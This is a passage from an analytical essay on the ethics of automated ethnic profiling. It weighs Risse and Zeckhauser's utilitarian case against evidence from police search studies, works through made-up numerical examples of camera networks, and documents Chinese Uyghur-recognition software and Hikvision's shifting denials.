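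The best policy lies between the two. The total is lowest when p/q² is the same for everyone, because shifting a little probability from one person to another then no longer helps. Each q must therefore be proportional to the square root of p. As Scientific American's *Face Value* explains, someone who is nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist should face three times as many checks.

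In the population of a million, members of G are twice as likely to offend, so the service should check them about 1.4 times as often as other people. Even with perfect labels, this reduces the expected number of checks needed to find a given offender from 1,000,000 to about 986,000, or by 1.4%. With the 90% classifier, the reduction is about 0.6%.

Keeping records of who has been checked would help more. A service that checked everyone once, starting with G, would need about 459,000 checks on average, compared with 500,000 in random order. Press calls this the authoritarian strategy. Risse and Zeckhauser's electronic card for Elmo Randolph's car would have done something similar for one driver. A camera network could do it for everybody, but only by recognising each face, so it would no longer be anonymous.

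The best policy in Press's model still gives some weight to risk, so his result doesn't show that ethnicity is useless. It does refute the intuitive rule that a group with twice the crime rate should face twice as many checks, at least where the police keep no record of past checks and offenders don't change their behaviour.

### What police searches find

Studies of real searches provide a check on these calculations, though they are about officers rather than software. Most compare hit rates, the share of searches that turn up something illegal. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The officers could then find more illegal items by searching fewer Black drivers and more white drivers.

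Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied a test of this kind to Maryland, where police were much more likely to search Black drivers. They concluded that the difference was consistent with unprejudiced officers trying to find as many drugs as possible. But their model implied that making officers ignore race could sometimes lead them to find more drugs.

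The share of searches that find contraband can be a misleading test of whether officers treat groups equally. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives the example of officers who search every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If the white drivers above that threshold have a 75% chance and the Black drivers a 50% chance, searches of Black drivers will succeed less often even though the officers apply the same standard to everyone. A higher success rate can also hide a lower standard for searching a group. In Raleigh, North Carolina, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers, but *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, and white drivers only when it was at least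 9%.

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, avoid most such errors by inferring discrimination only when police search a group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. Using 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, they found this pattern for Black people in 33 agencies and for Hispanic people in 32. The test can fail if risk is much easier to judge in one group than in another, and it doesn't measure how much contraband police miss because of discrimination.

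Feigenberg and Miller (2021) estimated this directly in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, using 5.0 million speeding stops by the Texas Highway Patrol between 2009 and 2015.

| Drivers | Stops that led to a search | Searches that found contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.2% | 33.0% |
| Hispanic | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| White | 0.8% | 36.5% |

They compared troopers who patrolled the same roads at the same times to find out whether extra searches were less productive than average ones. Some troopers searched far more drivers than others, and chance largely determined which trooper stopped a given driver. Troopers who searched twice as many drivers found contraband about twice as many times, so the extra searches were about as productive as the rest. In this setting, average hit rates are therefore a fair guide to what would happen if troopers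 shifted some searches from some drivers to others.

Feigenberg and Miller calculated that if troopers searched all three groups at the same rate, while making the same total number of searches, their hit rate would rise slightly, from 35.1% to 35.9% in the main estimate. So profiling produced no gain that could justify its burdens. Among drivers with no arrest record by the end of the period, troopers were about three times as likely to search Black drivers as white drivers.

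Less searching might encourage more Black and Hispanic drivers to carry contraband, which would undo the gain. Feigenberg and Miller found little sign of this. When Texas sent many troopers to the border in 2014, searches there rose sharply but the hit rate hardly changed. Drivers might still react to a bigger or better-known change, and troopers might resist an order to equalise their searches.

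The result is also only limited evidence against Risse and Zeckhauser's position, because they already doubted that drug searches on major highways were worthwhile. Only 3.6% of the contraband found in Texas was weapons, so the study provides little evidence about searches for guns in a violent neighbourhood, where they thought the case for profiling was stronger. But Risse and Zeckhauser gave no comparable measurements for those searches.

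Officers' labels are unreliable too. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2025) studied drivers whom state police in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once. Officers had recorded 9% of them as different races at different stops. Among drivers recorded as both white and Hispanic, the same driver was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when recorded as Hispanic, a difference of about a quarter of the average search rate. The driver's descent had not changed between stops, so the extra searches can't have reflected a real difference between groups. Software that labels the same person differently in different photographs would lead to searches that are arbitrary in the same way.

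### When the police can find out more

Risse and Zeckhauser limit their defence of profiling to situations where officers must choose quickly or from large numbers of people. Race is useful then because an officer can usually see it at a glance.

Automation changes both conditions. A computer can compare a number plate or a face with police records in seconds, so officers can decide quickly and still be well informed. But cameras observe far more people than officers can stop, which makes it more important to choose well among them.

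Ethnicity may add nothing once the police have better information. Suppose that in the population of a million, 15% of G and 5% of everyone else have a previous conviction for the crime in question. Suppose also that, both in G and outside it, 10.5 of every 1,000 people with a conviction are offenders, compared with 0.5 of every 1,000 without one. This gives the same crime rates as before, 2 per 1,000 in G and 1 per 1,000 outside it. Checking the 60,000 people with convictions would find 630 offenders, while checking the 180,000 people flagged by the classifier would find 270. Knowing the ethnicity of people whose records the police already had wouldn't help, because members of G are no more likely to offend than others with the same record.

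Real records are harder to interpret, partly because they reflect whom the police chose to arrest. Still, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that, after allowing for neighbourhood crime, socioeconomic conditions and policing, the data do not support the idea that Black Americans commit more violent crime than white Americans. If so, race is mostly a proxy for circumstances that the police could measure in other ways. Texas troopers, for example, could already look up drivers' criminal histories. Feigenberg and Miller found that, even among drivers with similar histories and neighbourhood incomes, searches of Black drivers were about 10% less likely to succeed.

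Officers on foot may also make poor use of what they know. According to *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk pedestrians they stopped. By frisking only people with a high estimated risk, they could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks.

Defenders of ethnic inference can reply that better information may be unavailable or more intrusive to obtain. Visitors from abroad may have no local records. A camera system has to identify people to look up their convictions, but it can estimate their ethnicity without identifying them. Someone who values anonymity might prefer a crude label to a search of their police file.

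This concern about the alternatives is reasonable, but it doesn't make the label more informative. In the invented population, the police would label a million people to find 72 more offenders than random checks would. Some alternatives, such as Capers's weapon scanner, require neither ethnicity nor identity. Others may fail just as badly. *Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2024) found that troopers were more likely to search the same driver in a car that suggested a low income, and that they would have found more contraband if they had ignored what the car suggested. Police who replace ethnicity with another shortcut therefore have to test that shortcut too.

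The reply is more persuasive when investigators have a witness's description of a particular offender and footage of a crowd, but know nothing else about the people in the footage. Starting with the 30% whom the classifier flags could spare many of the others from being identified, provided that the investigators widen the search if they don't find the offender.

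## What changes when profiling runs automatically on whole populations

An officer who stops a driver has to be present, spend time on the stop and be seen by the driver. A camera network that infers ethnicity can work unnoticed, at almost no cost per extra person, and make the same mistakes at every site. It also leaves records that can influence later policing or be used for purposes nobody intended when the cameras were installed. More accurate labels would not remove any of these differences. Risse and Zeckhauser had officers in mind in 2004, so some of their premises may not hold for cameras. One of the differences, however, seems at first to help their case.

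### Profiling that nobody notices

Risse and Zeckhauser weigh resentment, hurt and lost trust against profiling. People can feel these harms only if they know or suspect profiling is going on. A driver notices a stop even if the officer gives no reason for it, but nobody notices a camera attaching a label to a face. If the police use the labels only to decide whom to watch, the incremental harm seems to fall almost to zero, and the utilitarian argument for profiling gets stronger.

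Mogensen thinks secret profiling is a problem for critics who object to profiling because of its harms. Kennedy objects that profiling causes resentment, Lever that it publicly links Black people with crime, and Hellman that it sends a demeaning message. All three objections seem to depend on people knowing about the profiling.

The critics can answer that secret profiling still produces extra stops, which frighten people and occasionally end in death. Mogensen replies with an example in which police often use minor traffic offences as a pretext for searching cars, and a state starts requiring drivers to signal when they change lanes. Black drivers break the new rule more often, because fewer of them have driven in the neighbouring state that already has it. They will face more stops, but few people would object to the signalling law the way they object to profiling. So the extra stops don't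 seem to explain the whole objection. When police use a camera only to watch people, there are no extra stops.

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson accepts that secret and entirely harmless profiling might face no substantial moral objection, though he sees no persuasive case for it in the real world. Most opponents of profiling would find his view hard to accept. In a 2004 Gallup poll that Mogensen cites, 67% of Americans said that police may never use race to predict crime when deciding which motorists to stop. But Mogensen concedes that people may give such absolute answers because they assume existing profiling can't be reformed.

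Consequentialists can also reply that secret profiling may be exposed. The FBI's spying on mosques after September 11 is now public knowledge, and an ethnic inference system would involve vendors, technicians and officers, any of whom might talk. Suppose that open profiling would cause 10 units of resentment a year for ten years. A secret version would cause none unless someone exposed it, and then it would cause 300 units, because people would learn both that the police profiled them and that officials hid it. The secret version then does more expected harm than the open one if the chance of exposure over the ten years exceeds one in three.

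People may also change their behaviour because they suspect they are being profiled, for instance by staying away from a protest or a mosque. This could affect many people whom the system never flags, since they can't know that it hasn't. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns about police facial recognition, including errors, racial bias and privacy. The polling doesn't show that anyone has stayed away from anywhere, so the size of this effect is unknown.

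Secrecy reduces the benefits of profiling too. Risse and Zeckhauser argue that people who know the police target them more than average are less likely to turn to crime, which reduces the need for profiling later. If the system is secret, people don't know they are targeted, so it can deter them only by making arrest more likely in general. Secret profiling also breaks Risse and Zeckhauser's requirement that everybody be able to learn the reasoning behind profiling. They therefore cannot accept the apparent gain from secrecy, but a utilitarian who drops their fairness conditions could.

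### Small wrongs that form a pattern

Mogensen's own objection to secret profiling doesn't depend on how much harm it does. He starts from the fairness principle that it is to some degree wrong to treat someone worse than others because of a judgement about what that person deserves, if the judgement relies on a trait the person isn't responsible for and the person isn't responsible for its being used this way. Suspecting someone of a crime is a judgement of this kind, and people aren't responsible for their race.

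The principle does not cover police looking for a mugger whom the victim described as South Asian. If the man they detain is the mugger, he is responsible for their looking for a South Asian man. On this view, investigators could run a classifier on crowd footage to match a witness's description, but not to find members of a group with a high crime rate. The principle also doesn't cover a shop that counts its customers by ethnicity, because the shop makes no judgement about what they deserve. Labels that the police store and never act on are harder to classify. Mogensen notes that people disagree about whether a private judgement can wrong anybody, and he concentrates on judgements that affect how people are treated.

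The unfairness is minor on its own. Mogensen finds the same kind in charging young men more for car insurance and in looking for a white sniper. He argues that profiling Black Americans is worse because the reason against an act grows stronger when the act is part of a pattern of similar acts that together produce a terrible result. He borrows a case from Parfit in which many torturers each turn a dial too slightly for the victim to feel, but together leave the victim in agony.

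Mogensen thinks racial oppression builds up in the same way. The philosopher Marilyn Frye compared oppression to a birdcage, in which no single wire would hold the bird but all of them together do. Stopping someone because of their race contributes to racial oppression, but charging a Black man a higher insurance premium only because he is a man does not.

Some philosophers doubt that every turn of the dial could be harmless if the turns together cause harm. If they are right, at least some turns are harmful, and an ordinary count of harms can include them. Mogensen grants that his conclusion holds only for people who accept the principle about patterns. He also allows that profiling could reduce crime enough to benefit Black Americans overall and still be part of their oppression, and that a large enough benefit might outweigh the wrong.

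### Do the harms of racism overlap?

Risse and Zeckhauser suspect that the harms of racism are "subadditive", meaning that two practices together do less harm than the sum of their separate harms. They ask whether Black people who face discrimination in both schooling and jobs would be much better off if only one of these ended. If the harms of profiling overlap with those of other forms of racism in this way, banning profiling will bring little relief.

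Frye's birdcage has much the same structure, since a bird gains little when someone removes a single wire. But overlap isn't a good reason to leave the wire in place. Suppose that a society has four racist practices whose harms overlap:

| Practices left | Total harm | Saved by ending one more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 15 |
| 2 | 65 | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | – |

If ending each practice means losing 12 units of benefit, ending only one does more harm than good. A legislature that considers each practice separately, and assumes that the other three will continue, will keep all four. Yet ending all four would lose 48 units of benefit and prevent 90 units of harm. If harms overlap as Risse and Zeckhauser suspect, every other successful measure against racism strengthens the case for ending profiling.

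Overlap is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Risse and Zeckhauser's argument. In the table, a practice does the most harm when it is the only one left. But they claim that in a society without racism, profiling would cause no resentment and be little more than an inconvenience. If both claims were true of profiling, it would hurt Black Americans no more than it would hurt people who had never experienced racism, which is very hard to believe.

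Risse and Zeckhauser would do better to claim an overlap only for harms that have a limit. For example, someone who has no trust in the police can't lose any more of it. Delay, fear and wrongful arrest have no such limit, because they can happen again at every encounter.

### When another scan costs almost nothing

British police already scan faces in large numbers. More than 470,000 people passed live facial recognition cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces when they first used the technology (Elworthy, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, 2026). According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the London force uses the cameras to help officers find people on a watchlist, so these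 figures count scans for identification, not ethnic inference. They still indicate how many people a network could label by ethnicity.

By comparison, the 5.0 million speeding stops in Feigenberg and Miller's study of Texas average about 360,000 every six months statewide. One pilot in one part of London involved more encounters than that, though they were far more minor.

Scanning each face also costs little. London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces, or less than 64p a face (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). Most of that presumably went on equipment and staff, so scanning another face would have cost much less.

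A made-up example shows why the numbers matter. Suppose each police stop does 1 unit of harm and each automated ethnic label does a thousandth of a unit on average, because nearly all labels lead to nothing and a few lead to a stop.

| Practice | People stopped or labelled in a year | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' stops | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One site as busy as Croydon | 940,000 | 940 |
| A hundred such sites | 94 million | 94,000 |

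A single site does less than a tenth as much harm as the stops, but a hundred sites do more than nine times as much. If the average harm of a label were one ten-thousandth of a unit, the hundred sites would do slightly less harm than the stops. Nobody has measured this average, and it would depend heavily on how often officers acted on the labels.

Benefits would also grow with the network, but probably more slowly, because police need to find a wanted person only once, while innocent commuters pass the same cameras every day. Results so far have also been uneven, with about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras in Croydon and none directly from the rail trial.

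This is compatible with Risse and Zeckhauser's method, which compares the whole practice with its absence, but it undermines their estimate that profiling adds only modest harm. They were picturing police stops, which are limited by officers' time. Cameras also weaken their reply that police cannot search everyone on a street, because a camera network can at least label everyone there. Officers can still follow up only a few of the alerts.

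### The same mistake at every camera

Different officers make different mistakes, and sometimes record the same driver's race differently from one stop to the next, whereas a network that runs one classifier may mislabel the same person repeatedly.

Suppose a city has 20 checkpoints, and the software at each one wrongly flags 10% of the people outside the targeted group. If the mistakes at different checkpoints are unrelated, a person from outside the group who passes all 20 will get two wrong flags on average, and fewer than one person in 2,000 will get eight or more. If every checkpoint uses the same model and it always makes the same mistake about the same face, 10% of the people outside the group will get 20 wrong flags each and the rest will get none. Real systems fall between these two cases, because light and angle change from one photograph to the next.

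The average is two wrong flags per person in both cases, so a count of flags doesn't distinguish them. The usual tests of fairness between groups don't either, since error rates can be equal across groups while the same individuals are wrongly flagged again and again. A utilitarian will care about the difference if the twentieth flag does more harm than the first, as it might if the person starts to avoid the city centre.

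The difference also affects Risse and Zeckhauser's answer to Elmo Randolph, the dentist. They say that profiling needs to be justified in advance, by the number of stops people can expect, and that he happened to get far more. With a single classifier, the concentration of errors is more than bad luck, because the operator could find many of the people affected by testing the software on several photographs of each person. It is hard to tell someone that the expected burden was small when the operator could have known that theirs would be large.

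Businesses could produce the same result without coordinating. A man whom one shop's guard distrusts for no good reason can go to the shop next door. But if every shop in town leases the same software and it wrongly flags him, he has nowhere else to go, even though no single shop has treated him worse than the guard did. Buying from different vendors may not help much, because vendors that train on the same collections of faces are likely to make similar mistakes.

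A network could instead hold several equally accurate models and choose one at random for each scan. If the models made errors on different faces, this would spread the errors out, but far more people would be wrongly flagged occasionally. With unrelated errors at the 20 checkpoints, 88% of people outside the group would be wrongly flagged at least once, compared with 10% under a single consistent model. Random choice seems fairer if a flag leads to a glance from an officer, but much less attractive if it leads to a search.

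### Records that seem to confirm the profile

Risse and Zeckhauser assume a correlation between group membership and crime. Police usually learn of this correlation from their own records, which depend partly on whom they chose to check.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 5% of each are offenders. 60% of recorded offenders belong to A, but only because the police used to check A more. If the police divide their 1,000 yearly checks in proportion to these records, they make 600 checks on A and 400 on B, and find 30 offenders in A and 20 in B. The new records are again 60% A. The imbalance can last indefinitely, and each year's figures appear to confirm it.

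It gets worse if the police concentrate on the group that looks riskier. Suppose they divide checks in proportion to the square of each group's share of the previous year's recorded offenders:

| Year | Checks on A, proportional rule | Checks on A, squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 96% |

By the third year, B receives 38 checks under the squared rule. These checks have a one-in-seven chance of finding no offenders, in which case the police might conclude that B hardly offends.

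The loop comes from counting offenders instead of calculating how many each check finds. In the example, the police find offenders in 5% of their checks on either group, so comparing those rates would show that the groups were alike. Feigenberg and Miller's figures for Texas show how much the two measures can differ in real data. Because troopers searched Black drivers more often, they found contraband in about 7.3 of every 1,000 stops of Black drivers and 2.9 of every 1,000 stops of white drivers. Software trained on finds per stop would rate Black drivers as two and a half times as risky, even though searches of Black drivers succeeded slightly less often. The figures don't show that Texas trained any software this way.

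Inferring ethnicity also introduces classification errors. In the earlier example of a million people, 90 of the 270 offenders whom the classifier flagged did not belong to group G. If the police checked only flagged people and recorded the classifier's labels, all 270 would appear as members of G. The records would suggest that G committed all crimes of this kind, when its true share was 18%.

Profiling might also increase crime. Risse and Zeckhauser mention in footnotes that people who keep getting the message that society takes them for criminals may become inclined to act that way, and that people who see the police as hostile may be more willing to commit some crimes. They take no view on how often the second effect occurs. If either effect is large, profiling causes part of the correlation that justifies it.

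Officers' habits can produce the same loops. An automated system can run them faster because it can update its targets every night, and the numbers may look more objective to people who don't know how the police collected them. Checking some people at random would help break these loops by providing evidence about people the profile ignores.

### What happens to the label afterwards

An ethnicity label in a database may last for decades, whereas an officer's impression of a driver's race often leaves no trace. A shop might collect labels for marketing, sell them to a data broker when it closes, and never learn that a lender or a police force bought them. A later government could use the same records to single out a minority, as Chinese authorities have done with Uyghurs.

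Risse and Zeckhauser's electronic card for Randolph's car is a mild example of such a record. It would spare him repeat checks, but a card that police can scan remotely could also show them where he drives. Its use depends on rules about who may read it and what they may keep, and those rules can change after he installs it.

Reuse complicates Risse and Zeckhauser's test of incremental harm, which holds everything else in society constant. The harm of a stored label depends on what other people do with it later. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone will put a database to a seriously harmful use, the chance over twenty years is about 18%. An operator who deletes the labels every evening avoids nearly all of this risk and can still count each day's customers. The net-benefit criterion has a similar problem, because a group that gains from using labels against local robberies may gain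 nothing from the next use, and there is no guarantee that anyone will repeat the test.

Deleting the labels isn't enough if the operator keeps the footage, or the lists of numbers the software calculated from each face, because someone else can infer ethnicity from them later. A rule that covers only stored labels would miss this data, which software can use to recreate the labels within minutes.

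### Is software easier to control than officers?

Defenders of automation can point out that officers profile people too, often for reasons that are impossible to inspect. A chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022), in the part titled *Fairness and Nondiscrimination in AI Systems*, argues that computational profiling is easier in principle to monitor and control than human intuition because, at least for now, people program it consciously and explicitly. The chapter suggests that computational profiling may protect procedural fairness better than human judgement does, but says its greater scale is likely to deepen existing inequalities in many places.

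An auditor can run a classifier on 10,000 test faces, count its mistakes, change the threshold and run it again. Nobody can do that with an officer, who may behave differently when watched. A system can also log every alert and the name of the officer who responded. The rail police could report a single false match among more than 500,000 faces, a figure no force could give for officers who look for wanted people in a crowd by eye. If a court forbids ethnic inference, an engineer can turn it off at every camera the same day, while an officer's habit of noticing race may persist however much training the officer gets.

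But the chapter's premise about explicit programming fits ethnic classifiers poorly. Developers choose the categories and the training pictures, but nobody writes the rule that turns a face into a label, so auditors can't find it by reading the code. They can still test how often the labels are wrong, but to learn what officers do with the labels, they also have to trace alerts to the stops and searches that result.

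Logs create a further risk, because a complete log of ethnic alerts is itself a database of people's inferred ethnicity. The operator could limit this risk by giving the detailed log to an independent body for a short time and then keeping only totals for each site. Losing the details would make it harder to challenge an old alert, so the period would have to be long enough for people to learn about an alert and complain.

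Control also depends on whether anyone acts on the results. The rail trial produced clear but poor figures, yet Liang reports that London then expanded its use of live facial recognition. It may have had good reasons, including the arrests in Croydon. Still, an audit of an ethnic inference system would protect people only if somebody outside the police could see the results and had the power to stop the system.

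## Uyghur recognition in China

Chinese police buy software that picks out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people from Xinjiang in the north-west. The ministry in charge of the police also writes technical standards for such software, so an outside auditor has little chance of getting it switched off. No other use of ethnic inference is as well documented, and vendors and officials put much of the documentation online themselves.

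### The documents

IPVM, an American research organisation that covers the surveillance industry, found most of them. It is openly hostile to the companies and makes mistakes. IPVM first reported in its *Uniview PRC China Investigation* that the camera maker Uniview had co-written six police standards on ethnicity or skin colour, then corrected the number to two. But IPVM mostly quotes documents from the companies and police forces themselves, and the New York Times reported on the practice separately in 2019.

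The earliest document is a draft guideline on face recognition that the Ministry of Public Security wrote in 2017. Its entry for ethnicity recognition had two values, "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur", as quoted in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report by an IPVM director for an unofficial tribunal in London. According to IPVM, the draft required an accuracy of only 70%. IPVM could not find a final version.

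A police standard from the same year includes ethnicity and skin colour without naming any group. Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reported that another, from 2020, lists skin colours as white, black, yellow, brown and other. Dahua, a large camera maker, denied helping to write the standard. These features are officially only recommended, but Healy quotes a supplier of the standards who advises treating "recommended" as mandatory.

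In January 2018 Huawei tested whether face recognition software from another Chinese company, Megvii, would run on its servers and cameras. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) found a confidential report on the test on Huawei's website. The report listed a "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and recorded that it had passed. Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and deleted the report. Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the report on the record.

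Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, used its Chinese website to advertise a camera that recognised ethnicity, giving Uyghur and Han (China's majority group) as examples. The company claimed at least 90% accuracy for this and for easier tasks such as spotting glasses. Hikvision removed the page after IPVM asked about it in November 2019, when it had been up for about seven months.

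Healy also describes two Dahua documents, from December 2019 and March 2020, about software that gives police "real-time Uyghur warnings". The second listed "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the people the software could track, with no known criteria for identifying them. A software kit from a smaller rival, Tiandy, offered four values for race: yellow, black, white and "the Uyghurs". This list doesn't follow from any theory of race, but it might reflect police interest in finding Uyghurs.

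Several companies also mentioned ethnicity in patents. SenseTime's patent described searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. After journalists noticed, Huawei asked to amend one patent and Megvii promised to withdraw another, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed*. The companies said the wording did not reflect the systems' intended use. Patents are weaker evidence than the other documents, because companies often patent things they never build.

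### Use outside Xinjiang

IPVM found 12 government projects, dated from January 2018 to October 2019, that required Uyghur recognition. None was in Xinjiang. Most were for police forces, from Gansu in the north-west to Fujian on the south-east coast, but one was for a court in Guangxi and another was to modernise old housing estates in Jiangsu.

A tender shows what a buyer wanted but doesn't prove that the buyer received it. There is better evidence of use from Sanmenxia, a city in central China. The China Project's *'Automated racism'*, a summary of the New York Times report, says that a system there checked 500,000 times in one month of 2019 whether residents were Uyghurs.

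Nobody has published the error rates of the Sanmenxia system, but the two official accuracy figures give an idea of what they might mean. Suppose one face in every 1,000 was Uyghur, and the sensitivity and specificity were both equal to the stated accuracy:

| Accuracy | Uyghur faces flagged | Other faces flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Hikvision's claim) | 450 | 49,950 | 0.9% |
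| 70% (draft guideline) | 350 | 149,850 | 0.2% |

With either figure, nearly every alarm would be false, and police would probably have to raise the threshold and miss more Uyghurs. Such errors would usually be a reason to improve the software, but if the police use the alarms to persecute people, more accurate alarms will help them persecute more people.

### Hikvision's denials

Hikvision has said more than once that it ended minority recognition:

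| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | IPVM reports that Hikvision demonstrated an "ethnic minority" label at a conference |
| April 2019 | An unnamed source tells the New York Times that Hikvision began phasing the function out in 2018 |
| November 2019 | IPVM finds the camera listing with Uyghur and Han as attributes |
| By June 2020 | Hikvision tells the Danish newspaper Politiken that a firmware update removed the function |
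| July 2022 | Hikvision says it has stopped fitting cameras with such software |
| December 2022 | A contract for Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, specifies Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection |

Hikvision also told Politiken that the function was "not focused on any single ethnic group". IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* points out that this might describe the general minority label from 2018, which would leave it unclear what happened to the Uyghur label. The company offered no proof that it had removed either label.

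The 85-page, $6 million Chengmai contract included Uyghur detection in a product's "Standard Configuration", according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*. The China Project later corrected the article to say that the contract did not go directly to Hikvision. The contract therefore proves that a county still wanted the function, or had copied an old specification that included it, but doesn't prove that Hikvision delivered a working version. Hikvision did not answer IPVM's questions about it.

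### The position in 2025 and 2026

*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports on an Associated Press investigation that drew on leaked files and more than 100 interviews. Officials in Xinjiang graded residents by risk, often on a 100-point scale, and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or just being Uyghur. The authorities put around a million people into camps and prisons. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnicity.

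In December 2024 Hikvision ended its contracts with five local governments in Xinjiang, according to a Reuters report carried by AllSides (2024). Dahua also cancelled five that month. But Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study of Chinese procurement records for the Washington research group C4ADS, found that Hikvision and Uniview were still major manufacturers of the surveillance equipment that Chinese authorities buy. Kondi also found that police bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring biometric systems that use AI.

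The study covers 346,298 records, the latest from January 2026. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that it flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang that contained at least two surveillance terms, and that police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of them. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) lists some of the official phrases that the researchers searched for, including "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". This phrase suggests that ethnic alarms are an established category in the system, but it doesn't show how many recent contracts require one. C4ADS also warns that the authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts. There is therefore strong evidence that police are still buying biometric surveillance, but the public evidence for Uyghur recognition is mostly from 2022 or earlier.

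### Why Risse and Zeckhauser would condemn it

Risse and Zeckhauser rule out discrimination that is pejorative in intent or effect. A state that counts being Uyghur against people, and detains them on a massive scale, discriminates pejoratively in both ways. Risse and Zeckhauser also treat police abuse as separate from profiling, but in Xinjiang mass detention is one purpose of the surveillance.

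The Chinese government's best defence is security. Hundreds of people died in riots in Xinjiang in 2009, and bombs went off at a railway station in the region's capital in 2014. Uyghurs, like everyone else, benefit from protection against such attacks. But the crackdown fails the net-benefit criterion, because no plausible reduction in terrorism would outweigh the harm of detaining a million people. Strong urgency could justify extra police stops, but not internment.

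The security defence is weaker still in places such as Hangzhou, on the other side of the country from Xinjiang. Before the city hosted the Asian Games in 2023, its police commissioned an "anti-terrorism" system for tracking Uyghur students, in effect treating every Uyghur student as a terrorism risk. The winning bidder promised to monitor the students' movements and issue warnings of "abnormal behaviors", according to IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project*.

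Chinese officials deny ethnic profiling rather than defend it. The Foreign Ministry said the report on Huawei's test was slander and that facial recognition in China does not target any ethnic group. Risse and Zeckhauser require a government to explain profiling publicly, which it cannot do while denying that it profiles.

### Reflecting oppression and carrying it out

Some of the harm in China does come mainly from background injustice. Zuhre, a Uyghur who now lives in Turkey, told The China Project that she had been afraid to visit friends in case the cameras around their buildings set off an alarm. Much of her fear came from what the police had already done to her family, including her husband's 20-year prison sentence.

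But suppose an alarm leads officers to detain the person who triggered it. Risse and Zeckhauser list prison sentences among the harms that are not expressive, so the full harm of the detention counts against the alarm.

A tool reflects oppression if it hurts people because of what they associate with it, and carries out oppression if the oppressors use it to choose, find or control their victims. We can tell the two apart by imagining that the victims never learn about the tool. Zuhre would not fear the cameras, but the arrests would continue. A camera can do both kinds of harm, and only the first kind is "background" in Risse and Zeckhauser's sense.

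The camera contributes to the harm done by the police and the camps, even though it only attaches a label. If a later step in the system excused the camera's role, it would also excuse the police database, which only stores names, and the officer at the gate, who only checks them, leaving only the last guard responsible.

A better objection is that inferring ethnicity from faces may add little in Xinjiang itself, where the state has other ways to find out who is Uyghur. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, and many checkpoints read them. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how guards at a shopping mall stopped Vera Zhou, a student from a Muslim minority, after she scanned her card and looked into a camera. The police's central data platform, which Human Rights Watch analysed, links people's information to their identity numbers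 and prompts officers to investigate those it flags. Hikvision also won a project that required a face recognition camera at the entrance of each of 967 mosques in one county, and such cameras can record who is religious without labelling anyone's ethnicity.

Outside Xinjiang the software probably adds more, because Uyghurs are few and the police don't already know where they are. If an officer needed a minute to check each identity card, 500,000 checks would take about 8,300 hours, or a month's work for about 50 full-time officers. Few cities would use that much police time to look for a tiny minority, but software lets them search with far less.

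Even if Uyghur recognition software added only a little harm, that would not excuse it, because Risse and Zeckhauser object to pejorative discrimination regardless of how much harm it adds.

This case also exposes a fault in Risse and Zeckhauser's reasoning about American police. The Uyghur alarm's harm derives from an existing oppressive relationship, so by the argument they use to defend profiling, the alarm wouldn't contribute to that relationship either. They could still condemn the alarm because of the state's intentions, but a state can hide these. A better test is whether a practice helps to sustain the oppression. The Uyghur alarm clearly does, but the answer for American traffic stops depends on facts they didn't examine, such as whether profiling deepens segregation, as Lever suspects.

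### What a seller can promise

Almost all of Risse and Zeckhauser's conditions concern the police force or the society around it, and a camera company controls neither. The company can publish error rates and remove functions, but it can't make officers look for other evidence before they act on a label, or ensure that the targeted group has a say.

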